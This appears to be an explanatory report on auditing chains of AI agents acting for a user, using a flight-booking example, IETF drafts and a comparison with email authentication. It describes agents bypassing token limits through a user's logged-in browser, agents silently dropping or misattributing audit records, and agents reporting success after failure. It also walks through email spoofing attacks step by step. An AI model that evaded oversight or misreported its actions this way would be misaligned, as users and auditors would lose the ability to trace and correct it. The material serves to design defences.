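Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, proposes a record that travels with the task. It starts with the person's identity, their request (preferably in their own words) and the limits they declared. An *issuer*, such as the company behind Ana's assistant, signs this part. Each agent then adds an entry with a short summary of how it understood the task. Ana's record might read:

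| Author | Text |
|---|---|
| Ana | "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 June, 300 euros at most" |
| Her agent | "Ask the agency for a flight to Lisbon on 12 June, up to 300 euros" |
| The agency's agent | "Buy the best available seat to Lisbon on 12 June" |

An investigator could see at once where the limit disappeared. Dalugoda compares this drift to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Every agent may have stayed within its permissions, so no access check would have caught the error.

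The issuer signs every entry with a single key, and the agents sign nothing. Each signature also covers the entries before it, so an auditor can detect changes to them. The auditor needs only the issuer's public key and can check the record offline, even years later. But a valid signature on the last entry would prove only that the issuer recorded it under the name of the agency's agent. That agent may never have agreed to the entry or even known about it. Each new entry also requires contacting the issuer, so the agency's agent would have to ask the company behind Ana's assistant to sign. Dalugoda plans an optional version in which agents have their own keys.

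Since the October 2026 version, services must not use an HDP record to accept or refuse a request. Dalugoda thinks a second access check beside the system's own would give attackers another target. HDP therefore has to run alongside something that grants authority, such as OAuth tokens. One alternative is UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), in which each party signs a certificate that passes authority to the next, and authority can only narrow. Dalugoda considers such certificates better evidence of the authority that agents used. The draft suggests that systems with these certificates store the person's request and the agents' summaries inside them.

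An earlier paper, *HDP*, by Dalugoda (2026), reports that checking a ten-hop record takes under 2 milliseconds and that the record takes up about 4 to 8 kilobytes. The paper describes no test behind these figures, but the time is plausible because a ten-hop record has eleven signatures, and checking them at the paper's figure of under 100 microseconds each would take under 1.1 milliseconds. Adding entries would probably take longer, since each one needs a round trip to the issuer.

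### When the agent goes around the chain

All these designs assume that the agent uses the authority in its token. Suppose Ana's agent holds a token with a 300-euro limit but also controls a browser in which she is logged in to the agency. If the agent buys the ticket through the browser, it doesn't use the token, so the token's limit doesn't apply. Reece calls this kind of access *ambient authority*. To rule it out, the operator would have to keep Ana's passwords and open sessions away from the agent, or the agency would have to refuse agents that use her login, which it can do only if it recognises them as agents.

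On an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for delegating credentials, describes agents that shop for consumers across many retail sites. Some of these sites have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, so the agent has to use that cookie. Sweeney asks how a delegation chain should continue when one hop uses a cookie or an API key (a fixed secret that identifies a program or an account). If Ana's agent uses a cookie, her operator can record that it did, but the shop's log shows an ordinary customer.

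### When an agent drops or misfiles a record

Agents can also leave gaps in the chain. Suppose the agency's agent hands the search to a fare-finding agent, which chooses business class. The agency's agent could delete the last entry from an HDP record and present the shorter version, which would still pass verification because each signature covers only the entries up to that point. The agency's agent could also pass the task on without adding an entry. Comparing the last agent in the record with the agent that presented it would not reveal either gap, because both would be the agency's agent.

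Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the entries. Signed receipts for the records that others have seen would also help, because an investigator could compare a shortened record with the earlier one. Neither measure covers a handover that no such component monitors.

A complete record can also lead to the wrong person. In one of Dalugoda's examples, an agent works for both Alice and Carol, who are each allowed to update the same dataset. If the agent makes Carol's change but records it under Alice's task, all the signatures are valid and the change fits Alice's permissions. The trace then leads to Alice, and nothing in the record shows the mistake.

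### Stolen tokens and cancelled permissions

If a thief copies a bearer token from the agency's agent, the airline's log will attribute the thief's purchases to that agent, acting for Ana. A short lifetime leaves less time to reuse the token. Reece goes further and requires *proof of possession*, which ties a token to a key that the agent must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

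Cancelling permissions has a similar weakness. RFC 8693 does not tie the new token closely to the one it came from. If Ana cancels the token she gave her agent, the agency's agent may still hold a working token for the airline, unless the companies have arranged to pass on cancellations. An investigator would then find a purchase made with a valid token after Ana had withdrawn her permission.

### Between organisations with no shared trust

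The airline may not know the authorization server behind Ana's assistant. Reece divides this problem into getting the other organisation's public keys and knowing that they belong to the company they name. Publishing keys is easy, but somebody has to establish at first contact that a key belongs to a real company. After that, signed key changes can maintain that trust without repeating the first check.

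The airline could contact the assistant's company before every purchase to check Ana's permission. That would add delay, fail whenever the company's servers were down, and reveal to the company where Ana's agent was shopping. If the airline relies on stored information instead, it may miss that Ana withdrew her permission ten minutes ago. As a compromise, Reece proposes a maximum age for stored information, after which the airline should refuse the purchase.

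*Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes a way to obtain a token for a partner's service without exposing internal credentials. Reece considers a broader problem, in which agents from many organisations may meet without any earlier agreement. In August 2026, Reece found no widely deployed mechanism that lets a service independently verify a narrowing chain of authority that began in another organisation and names the person behind it, while also supporting cancellation and audits across both organisations. The airline will probably keep accepting tokens that name only the agency, with which it has a contract, and Ana's part of the chain will stay in the agency's records.

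## Attaching audit information to messages and actions

An investigator can join records from companies that don't share a log if each company stored the same reference number. For example, a hospital and an outside laboratory keep separate files on a blood sample, but both record the number on the tube. For Ana's flight, her agent would attach a number to its request, and the agency and the airline would store that number with their own entries and pass it on.

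### What distributed tracing records

Engineers already use such numbers to find slow or broken programs. One click in an online shop can set off requests to dozens of programs, and *distributed tracing* shows which program called which and how long each took. Trace Context, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2020, defines a line that each program adds to its web requests:

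```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The longest string is the *trace identifier*, which stays the same for the whole job. The string after it, the *parent identifier*, identifies the step that sent the request. The agency stores both when it receives the request, then sends the airline the same trace identifier with the agency's own step as the parent. An engineer can later collect every entry with that trace identifier and use the parent identifiers to put the steps in order.

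OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides software and a common format for producing these entries. Its conventions for AI agents standardize the names of operations, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and of details such as the agent's name and the model. By default, programs that follow the conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies because it may be sensitive. A trace of Ana's purchase might show that her agent contacted the agency and waited four seconds, but not the message with her 300-euro limit.

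The trace identifier shows that two events belonged to the same job, and the parent identifier shows which step led to which, but neither shows whether anyone authorized the work. An intruder who starts a job gets a valid trace. The `traceparent` line is unsigned, so a program can also copy Ana's trace identifier into an unrelated request.

Tracing systems can also have gaps that would make an audit unreliable. Many store only a sample of jobs, which is enough to find a slow program but doesn't help Ana if her purchase isn't in the sample. Trace Context lets a company replace incoming identifiers at the edge of its network to protect against abuse. If the airline did this, the identifiers in its entries would no longer match those in the agency's.

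### Who records what

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest Trace Context as a possible basis for auditing, but want to add identity, delegation and the state of permissions. In the September 2026 version of their architecture, each party records its own behaviour, and there is no central observer. The software Ana uses records her prompts and approvals, the agents record their decisions and handovers, and the services record what they carried out. An auditor combines these records afterwards. The draft does not cover using the records to block an action in progress, so they would not have stopped Ana's purchase.

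The draft proposes four types of record:

| Type | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Interaction record | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents |
| Action record | What was done, at the point where it took effect |
| Delegation record | Who passed authority to whom, with what scope and conditions |
| Authorization transition record | A change in permissions, such as an approval, a narrower scope, a withdrawal or an expiry |

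Each authorization transition record gives the agent's permissions before and after the change, what triggered it, and who was responsible. An auditor who replays these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given second.

To connect the records, each request carries an *audit context*. One option is to put it in the access token as an additional claim. When the agency's agent contacts the airline's agent, the claim might look like this:

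```json
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "del-2",
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "ana-assistant", "agency-agent"]
}
```

The other option is a set of HTTP headers, lines that accompany a web request. The draft suggests placeholder names such as `Audit-Trace-ID`, `Audit-Parent-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`. Headers would also work where there is no token, but they offer less protection because the agency's agent could change an ordinary header undetected, which it could not do with a claim in a signed token.

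The token may now contain two lists of the parties involved, the nested `act` claims and the simpler chain in the `audit` claim. The draft leaves how to reconcile them to future work, so an investigator who finds a different agent in each list has no agreed way to choose between them. The draft's sample token also contradicts its text by naming the agent, rather than the user, as the subject. A developer who copied the sample would produce tokens in which Ana appears only in the `audit` claim.

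### Working back from Ana's ticket

Suppose that all three companies use the architecture. With the draft's record types adapted to Ana's flight, they might hold these records, all with the trace identifier `trip-7f3a`:

| Record | Parent | Held by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1`, interaction | None | Ana's assistant | "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 June, 300 euros at most" |
| `auth-1`, authorization transition | `int-1` | Ana's assistant | Before: search flights. After: search flights and buy one ticket for up to 300 euros. Trigger: Ana's approval |
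| `del-1`, delegation | `auth-1` | Ana's assistant | Ana's agent to the agency's agent: buy one ticket for up to 300 euros |
| `del-2`, delegation | `del-1` | The agency | The agency's agent to the airline's agent: buy one ticket |
| `act-1`, action | `del-2` | The airline | Business-class ticket issued for 1,900 euros |

In full, the airline's action record might read:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
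  "trace_id": "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "del-2",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-02T10:00:12Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "ticketing.airline.example",
    "operation": "issue_ticket",
    "fare": "business, non-cancellable",
    "amount": "1900 EUR"
  },
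  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "ana-assistant", "agency-agent", "airline-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["flights.book"],
    "expires_at": "2026-06-02T10:01:00Z"
  }
}
```

The `fare` and `amount` fields are additions. The draft's own example, for a calendar entry, gives only the type of action, the target and the operation. Those fields alone would show that the airline issued a ticket, but not which one or at what price.

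An auditor could then work backwards:

1. The airline looks up Ana's booking number and finds `act-1`, which gives the trace identifier and names `del-2` as its parent.
2. The agency produces `del-2`. It allows the purchase of one ticket and contains no maximum price.
3. The parent of `del-2` is `del-1`, held by the company behind Ana's assistant. It contains the 300-euro limit, so the limit disappeared at the agency.
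4. The auditor follows `del-1` to `auth-1` and `int-1`, which show that Ana set the limit herself.
5. The auditor looks for later authorization transitions. If Ana had agreed at 9:58 to pay up to 2,000 euros, another record should show that the higher limit applied when the airline issued the ticket.

The agency could still object that it never received the limit, since `del-1` comes from Ana's side. The auditor would then need the agency's copy of the incoming request, or a signed token that contained the limit. The auditor should also read the messages between the agents. If the agency's agent left the limit out of the permission but wrote "the customer wants to stay under 300 euros" to the airline's agent, the agency would not be the only one at fault.

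All of this depends on three companies handing over their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a common search interface for auditors as optional future work. Until one exists, the auditor has to ask each company separately, and a company may not be able to search its records by trace identifier.

### A common format for agents' conversations

Interaction records are hard to compare, partly because each vendor stores conversations differently. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for session details, messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. The architecture draft treats this format as the main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents.

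When Birkholz, Heldt and Steele presented the format at an IETF meeting, they summed up the problem as "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" A verifiable conversation can show that nobody changed the log after someone signed it, and that the log contains a call to the airline, but the airline has to confirm whether it then issued a ticket. The reasons a model writes down in the log may also differ from what produced its choice.

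### Recording the action where it takes effect

An agent can misread a reply, report success after a failure, or come under an attacker's control. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want tools and services to record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reports. They also want an agent's records to be stored separately from the agent. An agent's records about itself are useful for monitoring, but outsiders can't rely on them as proof because the agent's side could later disown them.

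The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action record. In its overview, agents write action records and services write "service records", a type missing from the list of four. The later definition places the action record at the boundary where the action took effect, which for Ana is the airline's ticketing system. That definition is more useful in a dispute because the ticketing system can keep a correct record even if all three agents make mistakes.

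A check that enforces an agent's limits outside the model is a convenient place to record audit information. Neely mentions AI Passport, a product the software company ServiceNow launched in October 2026, which keeps an agent's limits outside the model. In the demonstration, the agent was allowed to process refunds under $25. If every refund has to pass such a check, it can record each attempt, including those it refuses.

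In an email discussion of the architecture, Sato (2026) proposes a way to keep a compromised agent from forging or dropping its own records: a separate program writes and signs them independently of both the agent and its operator. Sato is promoting his own company's design, but the basic idea matches the draft's separation between the agent and the store.

With two accounts of the same action, an auditor can compare them. They may disagree in several ways:

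| Agent's side | Airline's side | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a ticket | No record | The purchase failed and the agent reported success; the agent used a fake website; the airline failed to keep the record |
| No record | Sold a ticket | The agent or its operator dropped the record; a thief used the agent's token; the agent used a route that nobody monitored |
| Paid 280 euros | Charged 1,900 euros | The agent misread the price; a program in between changed the request; one side altered its record |

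The draft has no rule for deciding which account to believe. The airline is usually the better source on what happened, because its system issued the ticket while the agent only received a reply. The airline never saw Ana's conversation, though, so the agent's side can better explain why the ticket was bought. The airline's record is also not neutral, because the airline earned 1,900 euros from the sale. Ana's card statement, which comes from neither side, can settle the amount, and a request signed with the agency's key can settle what the agency asked for.

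Even an unresolved disagreement is useful, because an investigator who had only the agent's record of a 280-euro purchase would have no reason to doubt it.

### What the architecture leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their design does not solve. The first is that a service may refuse to record what happened. If the airline keeps no records, Ana still has her ticket and the agency still has `del-2`, but nobody can check what the airline's agent received or did with it. A technical standard would not force the airline to keep records, and the proposed working group would not define auditing policies or compliance rules, according to the charter that Birkholz (2026) circulated in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. An obligation to keep records would have to come from law or from contracts, such as the one between the agency and the airline.

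Collusion among all the operators is harder to detect than tampering by one. If only the agency rewrites its records, they will conflict with those of the airline and Ana's assistant. But if all three companies agree to record Ana's limit as 2,000 euros, every identifier can match and the history will look complete. Ana's best defence would be her own copy of the request, stored somewhere none of them controls.

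The draft also does not address the model's *alignment*, which here means whether the model pursues what its principal wants. If Ana's agent stayed within her limit but favoured one airline over cheaper ones, accurate records would reveal this only if they also included the offers it passed over.

A record may name `agency-agent` without showing which running copy of that program made the purchase. If the agency runs 500 copies, an investigator needs to know which one handled Ana's request, or at least have the trace identifier in that copy's log. Flanagan describes a discussion at the November 2026 IETF meeting about distinguishing a piece of software from its individual instances.

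Shops that recognise customers by a session cookie are another gap. Sweeney asked for guidance on delegation chains that pass through such shops, and Kühlewind replied that composing the chains was outside the scope of the proposed work. Kühlewind still thought the auditing architecture should be usable with mechanisms other than OAuth. Ana's agent could send an audit header along with the cookie, but the shop would have to store it.

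### The path through the IETF

Kühlewind announced the first version of the architecture on 19 May 2026, three days before the deadline for requesting a *birds-of-a-feather session* (BoF) at the July meeting. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss whether a problem is clear enough, and interests enough people, to justify a new working group.

Thomas Fossati, a participant on the mailing list, immediately noted "quite a lot of overlap" with four existing groups, which work on OAuth, identities for running software (WIMSE), transparency logs (SCITT) and attestation (RATS). He called the overlap "both good and bad" and suggested showing the groups the proposal early to reduce the risk of conflict. Birkholz forwarded the charter to the attestation group the same day. None of the four groups had formally objected.

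Kühlewind's request for a session, last revised on 28 May, acknowledged the overlap. It listed the same four groups and two more, which work on HTTP and on authenticating automated visitors to websites. Most of the planned work was adapting existing standards, with a new HTTP header and possibly additions to OAuth tokens. The only entirely new part was a data model for the records.

The proposal also became narrower. In the same email discussion, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind answered that the new group would rely on identifiers from other groups, and added a sentence saying so to the charter. This avoids duplicate work, but it means the `actor` field in an audit record can only be as reliable as an identity system the group does not control.

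The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. The request's public history doesn't include a reason, so it is unclear whether the overlap contributed to the decision.

The agenda for the session that did take place, at IETF 127 in November 2026, set aside 90 minutes and excluded presentations of specific solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to give an overview of the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers then had five minutes each to present use cases covering individual users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was 30 minutes of open discussion of the scope and charter.

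The IETF's leadership decides separately whether a BoF leads to a working group. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft will expire on 11 March 2027 unless they publish a new version.

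## How email authenticates a sender, and how senders are still spoofed

Email had many of these problems long before agents did. A message can pass through several companies' servers, some of which change it, and the recipient wants to know who sent it. Since the early 2000s, engineers have added one check after another, and attackers have found ways around most of them.

### Why anyone could write any address

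Suppose the booking agency emails Ana a confirmation. The agency's server contacts her university's mail server and sends this, using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP):

```
MAIL FROM: <bounces@agency.example>
RCPT TO: <ana@university.example>

From: Bookings <bookings@agency.example>
To: ana@university.example
Subject: Your flight to Lisbon

Your ticket is booked. Price: 280 euros.
```

The top two lines are the *envelope*, which servers use to deliver the message or return it if delivery fails. Ana's mail program normally shows her only the `From` address below. The two sender addresses can differ, just as the name at the bottom of a letter can differ from the return address on its envelope.

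SMTP's original design checks neither address, so any computer on the internet could pose as any sender, as Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) explain in *Composition Kills*. A fraudster with a mail server could write `bookings@agency.example` in the `From` line and ask Ana to pay again into a new account. SMTP messages can also contain several other sender fields, so anyone adding authentication first had to decide which field to authenticate.

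### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

With the *Sender Policy Framework* (SPF), the agency publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list goes into the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names:

```
agency.example  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
```

This entry permits only one server. When the confirmation arrives, the university looks up the domain given in `MAIL FROM` and checks whether the sending server is on that domain's list.

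*DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM) uses a digital signature instead. The agency's server signs the message and adds a line like this:

```
DKIM-Signature: d=agency.example; s=june; h=from:to:subject; bh=...; b=...
```

`d` is the signing domain, `h` lists the signed header lines, `bh` is the hash of the text and `b` is the signature. The university uses `s` to find the right public key in the agency's DNS entries. If someone had changed the price in transit, the check would fail.

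Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the address that Ana sees. The fraudster can put their own domain, `fraud.example`, in `MAIL FROM`, sign the message with that domain's key and still write the agency's address in the `From` line. Both checks would pass because they would be checking `fraud.example`.

DMARC (*Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance*) closes this gap by requiring SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the one in the `From` line. By default, `mail.agency.example` matches `agency.example`, but the agency can require an exact match. The agency also publishes a policy for messages that fail: *none* (no special treatment), *quarantine* (treat as suspicious) or *reject*. The current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), put DMARC on the IETF's standards track in May 2026.

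| Ana's message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes directly from the agency | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Comes from the fraudster | Pass for `fraud.example` | Pass for `fraud.example` | Fail, since neither domain matches |
| Comes through simple forwarding | Fail | Pass | Pass, thanks to DKIM |
| Comes through a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |

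### Honest messages that fail

The last two rows of the table show legitimate mail. If Ana has her university mail forwarded to a private account, her private provider receives a message from `agency.example` sent by the university's server, which isn't on the agency's SPF list. The agency can't list every server that might forward its mail, because it doesn't know where its customers have their mail sent. The DKIM signature remains valid if the university doesn't change anything the signature covers.

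A mailing list usually changes the message, such as by adding "[Travel]" to the subject or an unsubscribe link at the bottom, and either change breaks the agency's signature. A list can avoid the DMARC failure by writing its own address in the `From` line, but then Ana no longer sees who wrote the message.

The *Authenticated Received Chain* (ARC), which the IETF finalized in 2019, was meant to preserve the earlier authentication results. The mailing list would check the agency's message on arrival, record that DKIM had passed, make its changes, and sign both the record and the changed message. The next server would add its own record and seal the chain. Ana's provider could then see that the message had passed DKIM before the list changed it, and accept it despite the DMARC failure.

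But a fraudster can also run a mailing list, and its server can falsely record that DKIM passed for the agency, then validly sign that record. So Ana's provider has to know which intermediaries to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that nobody managed to build an internet-scale reputation system for this in ten years of trying. Providers instead made lists of trusted intermediaries by hand, which worked between partners but not for the huge and changing set of servers that forward mail. ARC also recorded that an intermediary had handled a message, but not what it had changed.

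Adams and Levine sum up the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust". They recommend that operators stop deploying ARC across the internet and use it only within their own systems, if at all. In a February 2026 email thread, *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Brotman, 2026), participants discussed retiring ARC before its successor was ready. In April, the IETF's leadership gave the DMARC working group a new charter solely to retire ARC, according to *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)* (Azad, 2026). Adams and Levine's April draft was due to expire on 24 October, and a related IETF draft from 1 November still described ARC as experimental.

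### Sending a signed message again

A DKIM signature stays valid however often someone resends the message. A fraudster can open an account with a reputable provider, email themselves one fraudulent offer, and receive it with the provider's signature. They can then send that signed message to a million people from their own servers. Any limit the provider sets on how many messages an account can send doesn't prevent this, because the account sent only one.

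Attackers could also change parts of an email that the signature did not cover. Chen and colleagues found that American Airlines signed only the `From` line and the text. Anyone who had received one of its emails could write a new subject, turn the original text into an attachment and send the result with a valid signature. The card company Discover used an option that signs only a stated length of the text, so an attacker could add text after that point. By also changing the message's format, the attacker could make Gmail display only the added text.

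Senders can prevent much of this by signing all the important lines. They can also list `from` twice among the signed lines, which makes the signature fail if anyone adds a second `From` line. Of the ten providers in the 2020 study, only Yahoo did so.

### Two programs, two readings

At least six programs may process an email before the recipient sees it. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when those programs interpret the same message differently. They tested ten email providers and 19 programs for reading mail, ten of which were web interfaces. To rule out careless configuration as the cause of any successful spoofing, they assumed that the impersonated company had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and that the recipient's provider rejected messages that failed authentication.

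They found 18 types of attack. In one of the simplest, the message has two `From` lines:

```
From: <any@fraud.example>
From: <bookings@agency.example>
```

The email standard allows only one `From` line, but 19 of the 29 servers and reading programs accepted messages with two. In one attack, Apple's iCloud server checked the first address, which passed because the fraudster owned that domain, but the iCloud website displayed the second.

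Another attack exploited a mismatch between two programs on Gmail's own servers. The attacker put an invisible character, which some programming languages treat as the end of a text, into the name of the signing key. Gmail's DNS program stopped reading at that character and fetched the attacker's key, but its DKIM program read the whole name and treated the key as a legitimate company's. Gmail then showed a forged message as signed by facebook.com.

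Six of the ten providers were vulnerable to this second kind of attack, which works within a single server. All ten were vulnerable to attacks that exploit mismatches between the server and the program used to read the message, and to attacks that replay a signature with misleading additions. Many of these weaknesses came from intended features, such as tolerance for badly formatted messages, and were harmless until someone combined two programs that tolerated different things.

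These results describe email as it was in 2020. By the time the paper appeared, Google had fixed the invisible-character attack and one of the replay attacks, and Zoho had changed its servers. Microsoft disregarded the report because it considered the attacks social engineering, and Yahoo mistook them for a DNS configuration problem.

### Using a forwarder to launder a message

In *Forward Pass*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) examined forwarding at 16 email providers and four mailing list services. They opened test accounts at each and set up three domains with different DMARC policies. They sent genuine and spoofed messages through every combination of forwarder and recipient, and recorded whether each message reached the inbox, went to spam or was refused. The services used four different forwarding methods, since no standard prescribes one.

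The most damaging of their four attacks could impersonate the US State Department, whose policy was *reject*:

1. The attacker opened an ordinary Outlook account, set it to forward all mail to the victim's Gmail address, and added `bush@state.gov` to its trusted senders.
2. From another server, the attacker sent this account a message with `bush@state.gov` in the `From` line. The message failed DMARC, but Outlook forwarded it because the account trusted that address.
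3. While forwarding, Outlook copied the `From` address into `MAIL FROM`.
4. Gmail received a message from `state.gov` sent by an Outlook server. The State Department used Outlook for its own mail, so its SPF list included Outlook's servers. SPF passed, the domains matched, and the message reached the inbox without a warning.

When the State Department listed Outlook's servers, it in effect trusted Outlook to keep other customers from using the department's name. Outlook did this for mail its customers wrote but not for mail they forwarded, so an attacker could spoof the department without breaking a signature or stealing a password. Liu and colleagues found that more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32% of US government (.gov) domains were open to the attack through Outlook or one of five other providers.

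ARC itself enabled another of the attacks. Zoho misread the ARC records that Fastmail added and treated messages that had failed every check as having passed. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen et al., 2020) had first documented Zoho's error.

By publication, Zoho, Gmail, Hushmail and Freemail had fixed the problems Liu and colleagues reported. Microsoft had started rejecting spoofed messages from domains with a *reject* policy, which should stop the State Department attack but not attacks on domains with weaker policies. Apple had partly fixed iCloud, and the mailing list service Gaggle said it would start enforcing DMARC. Mail2World was still vulnerable, and Runbox did not consider the problem a vulnerability.

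These fixes protect other companies' users more than the forwarder's own, so a forwarder has little reason to adopt them quickly. Liu and colleagues wanted receivers to enforce every *reject* policy. The 2026 standard instead tells receivers not to reject a message solely because of such a policy, as The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained* points out. This protects legitimate mail whose authentication broke in transit, but leaves more of the decision to each receiver's other filters.

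### DKIM2

An IETF working group is developing a successor to DKIM that also takes over parts of ARC. In the current draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), an intermediary that changes a message has to record how to undo the change. If a mailing list added "[Travel]" to the subject of Ana's confirmation and a footer below its single line of text, its *recipe* might be:

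```json
{
  "h": { "subject": [ { "d": ["Your flight to Lisbon"] } ] },
  "b": [ { "c": [1, 1] } ]
}
```

Ana's provider would restore the old subject, keep only line 1 of the text, and check the result against the hashes the agency signed. This would show that the agency wrote the line about the price and that the footer came from the list.

An intermediary that cannot make a change reversible can use a *null recipe* to declare that nobody can rebuild the earlier text. The message then does not count as fully verified, but a receiver may still accept it, for example because the receiver has a contract with the intermediary. Null recipes are not available for header lines such as the subject.

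Each signature also covers the envelope addresses for that step. If the agency signed a message for delivery to the fraudster, Ana's provider would notice that the signed address was not hers. The fraudster could add another signature for the delivery to Ana, but that would identify the fraudster's domain as an intermediary. An intermediary that sends copies to several people must set an "exploded" flag. A large provider that receives thousands of copies without the flag has good reason to suspect a replay. A message also fails DKIM2 verification if its `From` line contains more than one address, a technique used in some of the 2020 attacks.

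The draft dates from 1 November 2026 and is not yet a standard. As of August, no major mailbox provider supported DKIM2, according to *DKIM2 Explained* (2026), by the email security company PowerDMARC.

### What carries over to agents

An agent that rewrites a task is like a mailing list in this respect. Suppose Ana's agent signs a request with the 300-euro limit, and the agency's agent writes a new request to the airline without it. Her agent's signature does not cover the new text. If the agency followed ARC's example, it would sign a statement that it had received a valid request, but the airline would still not know that the agency had dropped the limit. DKIM2's approach is better for tracing because it preserves what came in as well as what went out. The intent chain draft for agents records hashes of both.

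A permission that an agent can use twice resembles an email signature that can be replayed. DKIM2 names the recipient at each step, and the `aud` claim in an access token similarly names the service that may accept it. Neither is enough to prevent a second use at the same place, so the recipient must also keep a record of what it has already accepted. Clayton and colleagues note that counting copies doesn't help a receiver that sees only one. Similarly, if Ana's agent used one permission at two agencies, each would see a single, valid purchase. Her wallet could more easily detect the reuse, since both payments would go through it.

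When a request contains the same information twice, there is a risk that two programs will read it differently. In the auditing architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, a token may list the parties in both its `act` claims and its `audit` claim. If the airline's access check read one list and its logging program read the other, an attacker who could make them differ might buy a ticket as one agent and appear in the log as another. This hypothetical attack has the same form as the one with two `From` lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that mail servers pass the verified address directly to the reading program, so it doesn't have to interpret the message again. An airline could likewise have its access check write the verified identity into the log.

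Email has a field for delegation. If an assistant sends a message for a manager, the `From` line names the manager and the `Sender` line names the assistant. Some mail programs display this as "on behalf of". Ma, Chen and colleagues found in *FakeBehalf* that nothing verified the `Sender` line, so an attacker could write any name there. Messages with a false `Sender` reached the inbox at all 16 providers they tested. In more elaborate attacks, eight of the providers and all 20 mail programs could present the false sender as the message's author, without showing a warning or the attacker's address.

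Ma and colleagues also showed 50 people one of four versions of an email, each with a different "on behalf of" address. Misleading addresses led half of the participants to judge a spoofed message legitimate. That share is uncertain because the sample was small, but the technical finding doesn't depend on it. An unsigned `Audit-On-Behalf-Of` header on an agent's request would have the same weakness, and a log that copied the header would preserve any false name in it.

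A fraudster can also register `agency-bookings.example`, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, and pass every check. Herr and Levine state that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name, and that DMARC does not address lookalike domains or misleading display names. Similarly, a verified agent identity can show that a request came from the agency's agent, but not that the agency is reputable or that its agent followed Ana's instructions.

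DMARC can confirm that a message came from `agency.example`, but not which employee wrote it. Liu and colleagues note that attempts to authenticate individual senders have long failed because there was no practical way to tie people to keys on a large scale. PGP, the best-known system, remained a niche product. Tracing an action to Ana therefore requires authenticating an individual, which email never achieved for most of its users.

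### Where the comparison fails

A mailing list is supposed to deliver roughly what it received, so any large change is suspicious, whereas an agent is supposed to produce something new. When Ana's agent turns "a cheap flight to Lisbon" into a list of searches and then a purchase, her request can't be recovered by removing a footer. A DKIM2 recipe could restore it only by quoting it in full, which amounts to storing the request beside the agent's own message. Somebody would still have to judge whether the purchase was a reasonable way to carry out her request, because comparing hashes can't show that.

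Agents may have it easier than email in another respect. Email has to accept messages from strangers, so ARC needed a reputation system that nobody could build. ARC did work where the parties had existing arrangements, and the agency and the airline already have a contract. A signed history of Ana's request could be useful between them, even if it would not work among all the agents on the internet. Ana's own agent would still face email's problem when contacting an agency it has never dealt with.

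The airline also needs more of a request's history than Ana's mail provider needs of a message's. The provider mainly has to decide whether a message belongs in her inbox, and it can often do so knowing only one domain that takes responsibility for the message and how that domain has behaved before. A mailing list that replaces the author's address with its own can therefore satisfy DMARC. If the agency similarly replaced Ana's name with its own on her request, the airline would have a properly authenticated order from a company it trusts, but no record of Ana or her 300-euro limit.

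## How email authentication came to be adopted, and where agent identification stands

DMARC protects Ana from a forged booking confirmation only if the agency has published a policy. In 2014, two years after DMARC's introduction, 0.5% of the million most popular domains had one. By July 2026 the share was 46%, but the owners of more than half of those domains still did not ask receivers to act on all forged mail. Agents have only begun to identify themselves. They face some of the same obstacles, and many websites also refuse visitors that identify themselves as AI agents, a problem email senders did not have.

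### Why publishing a policy spread slowly

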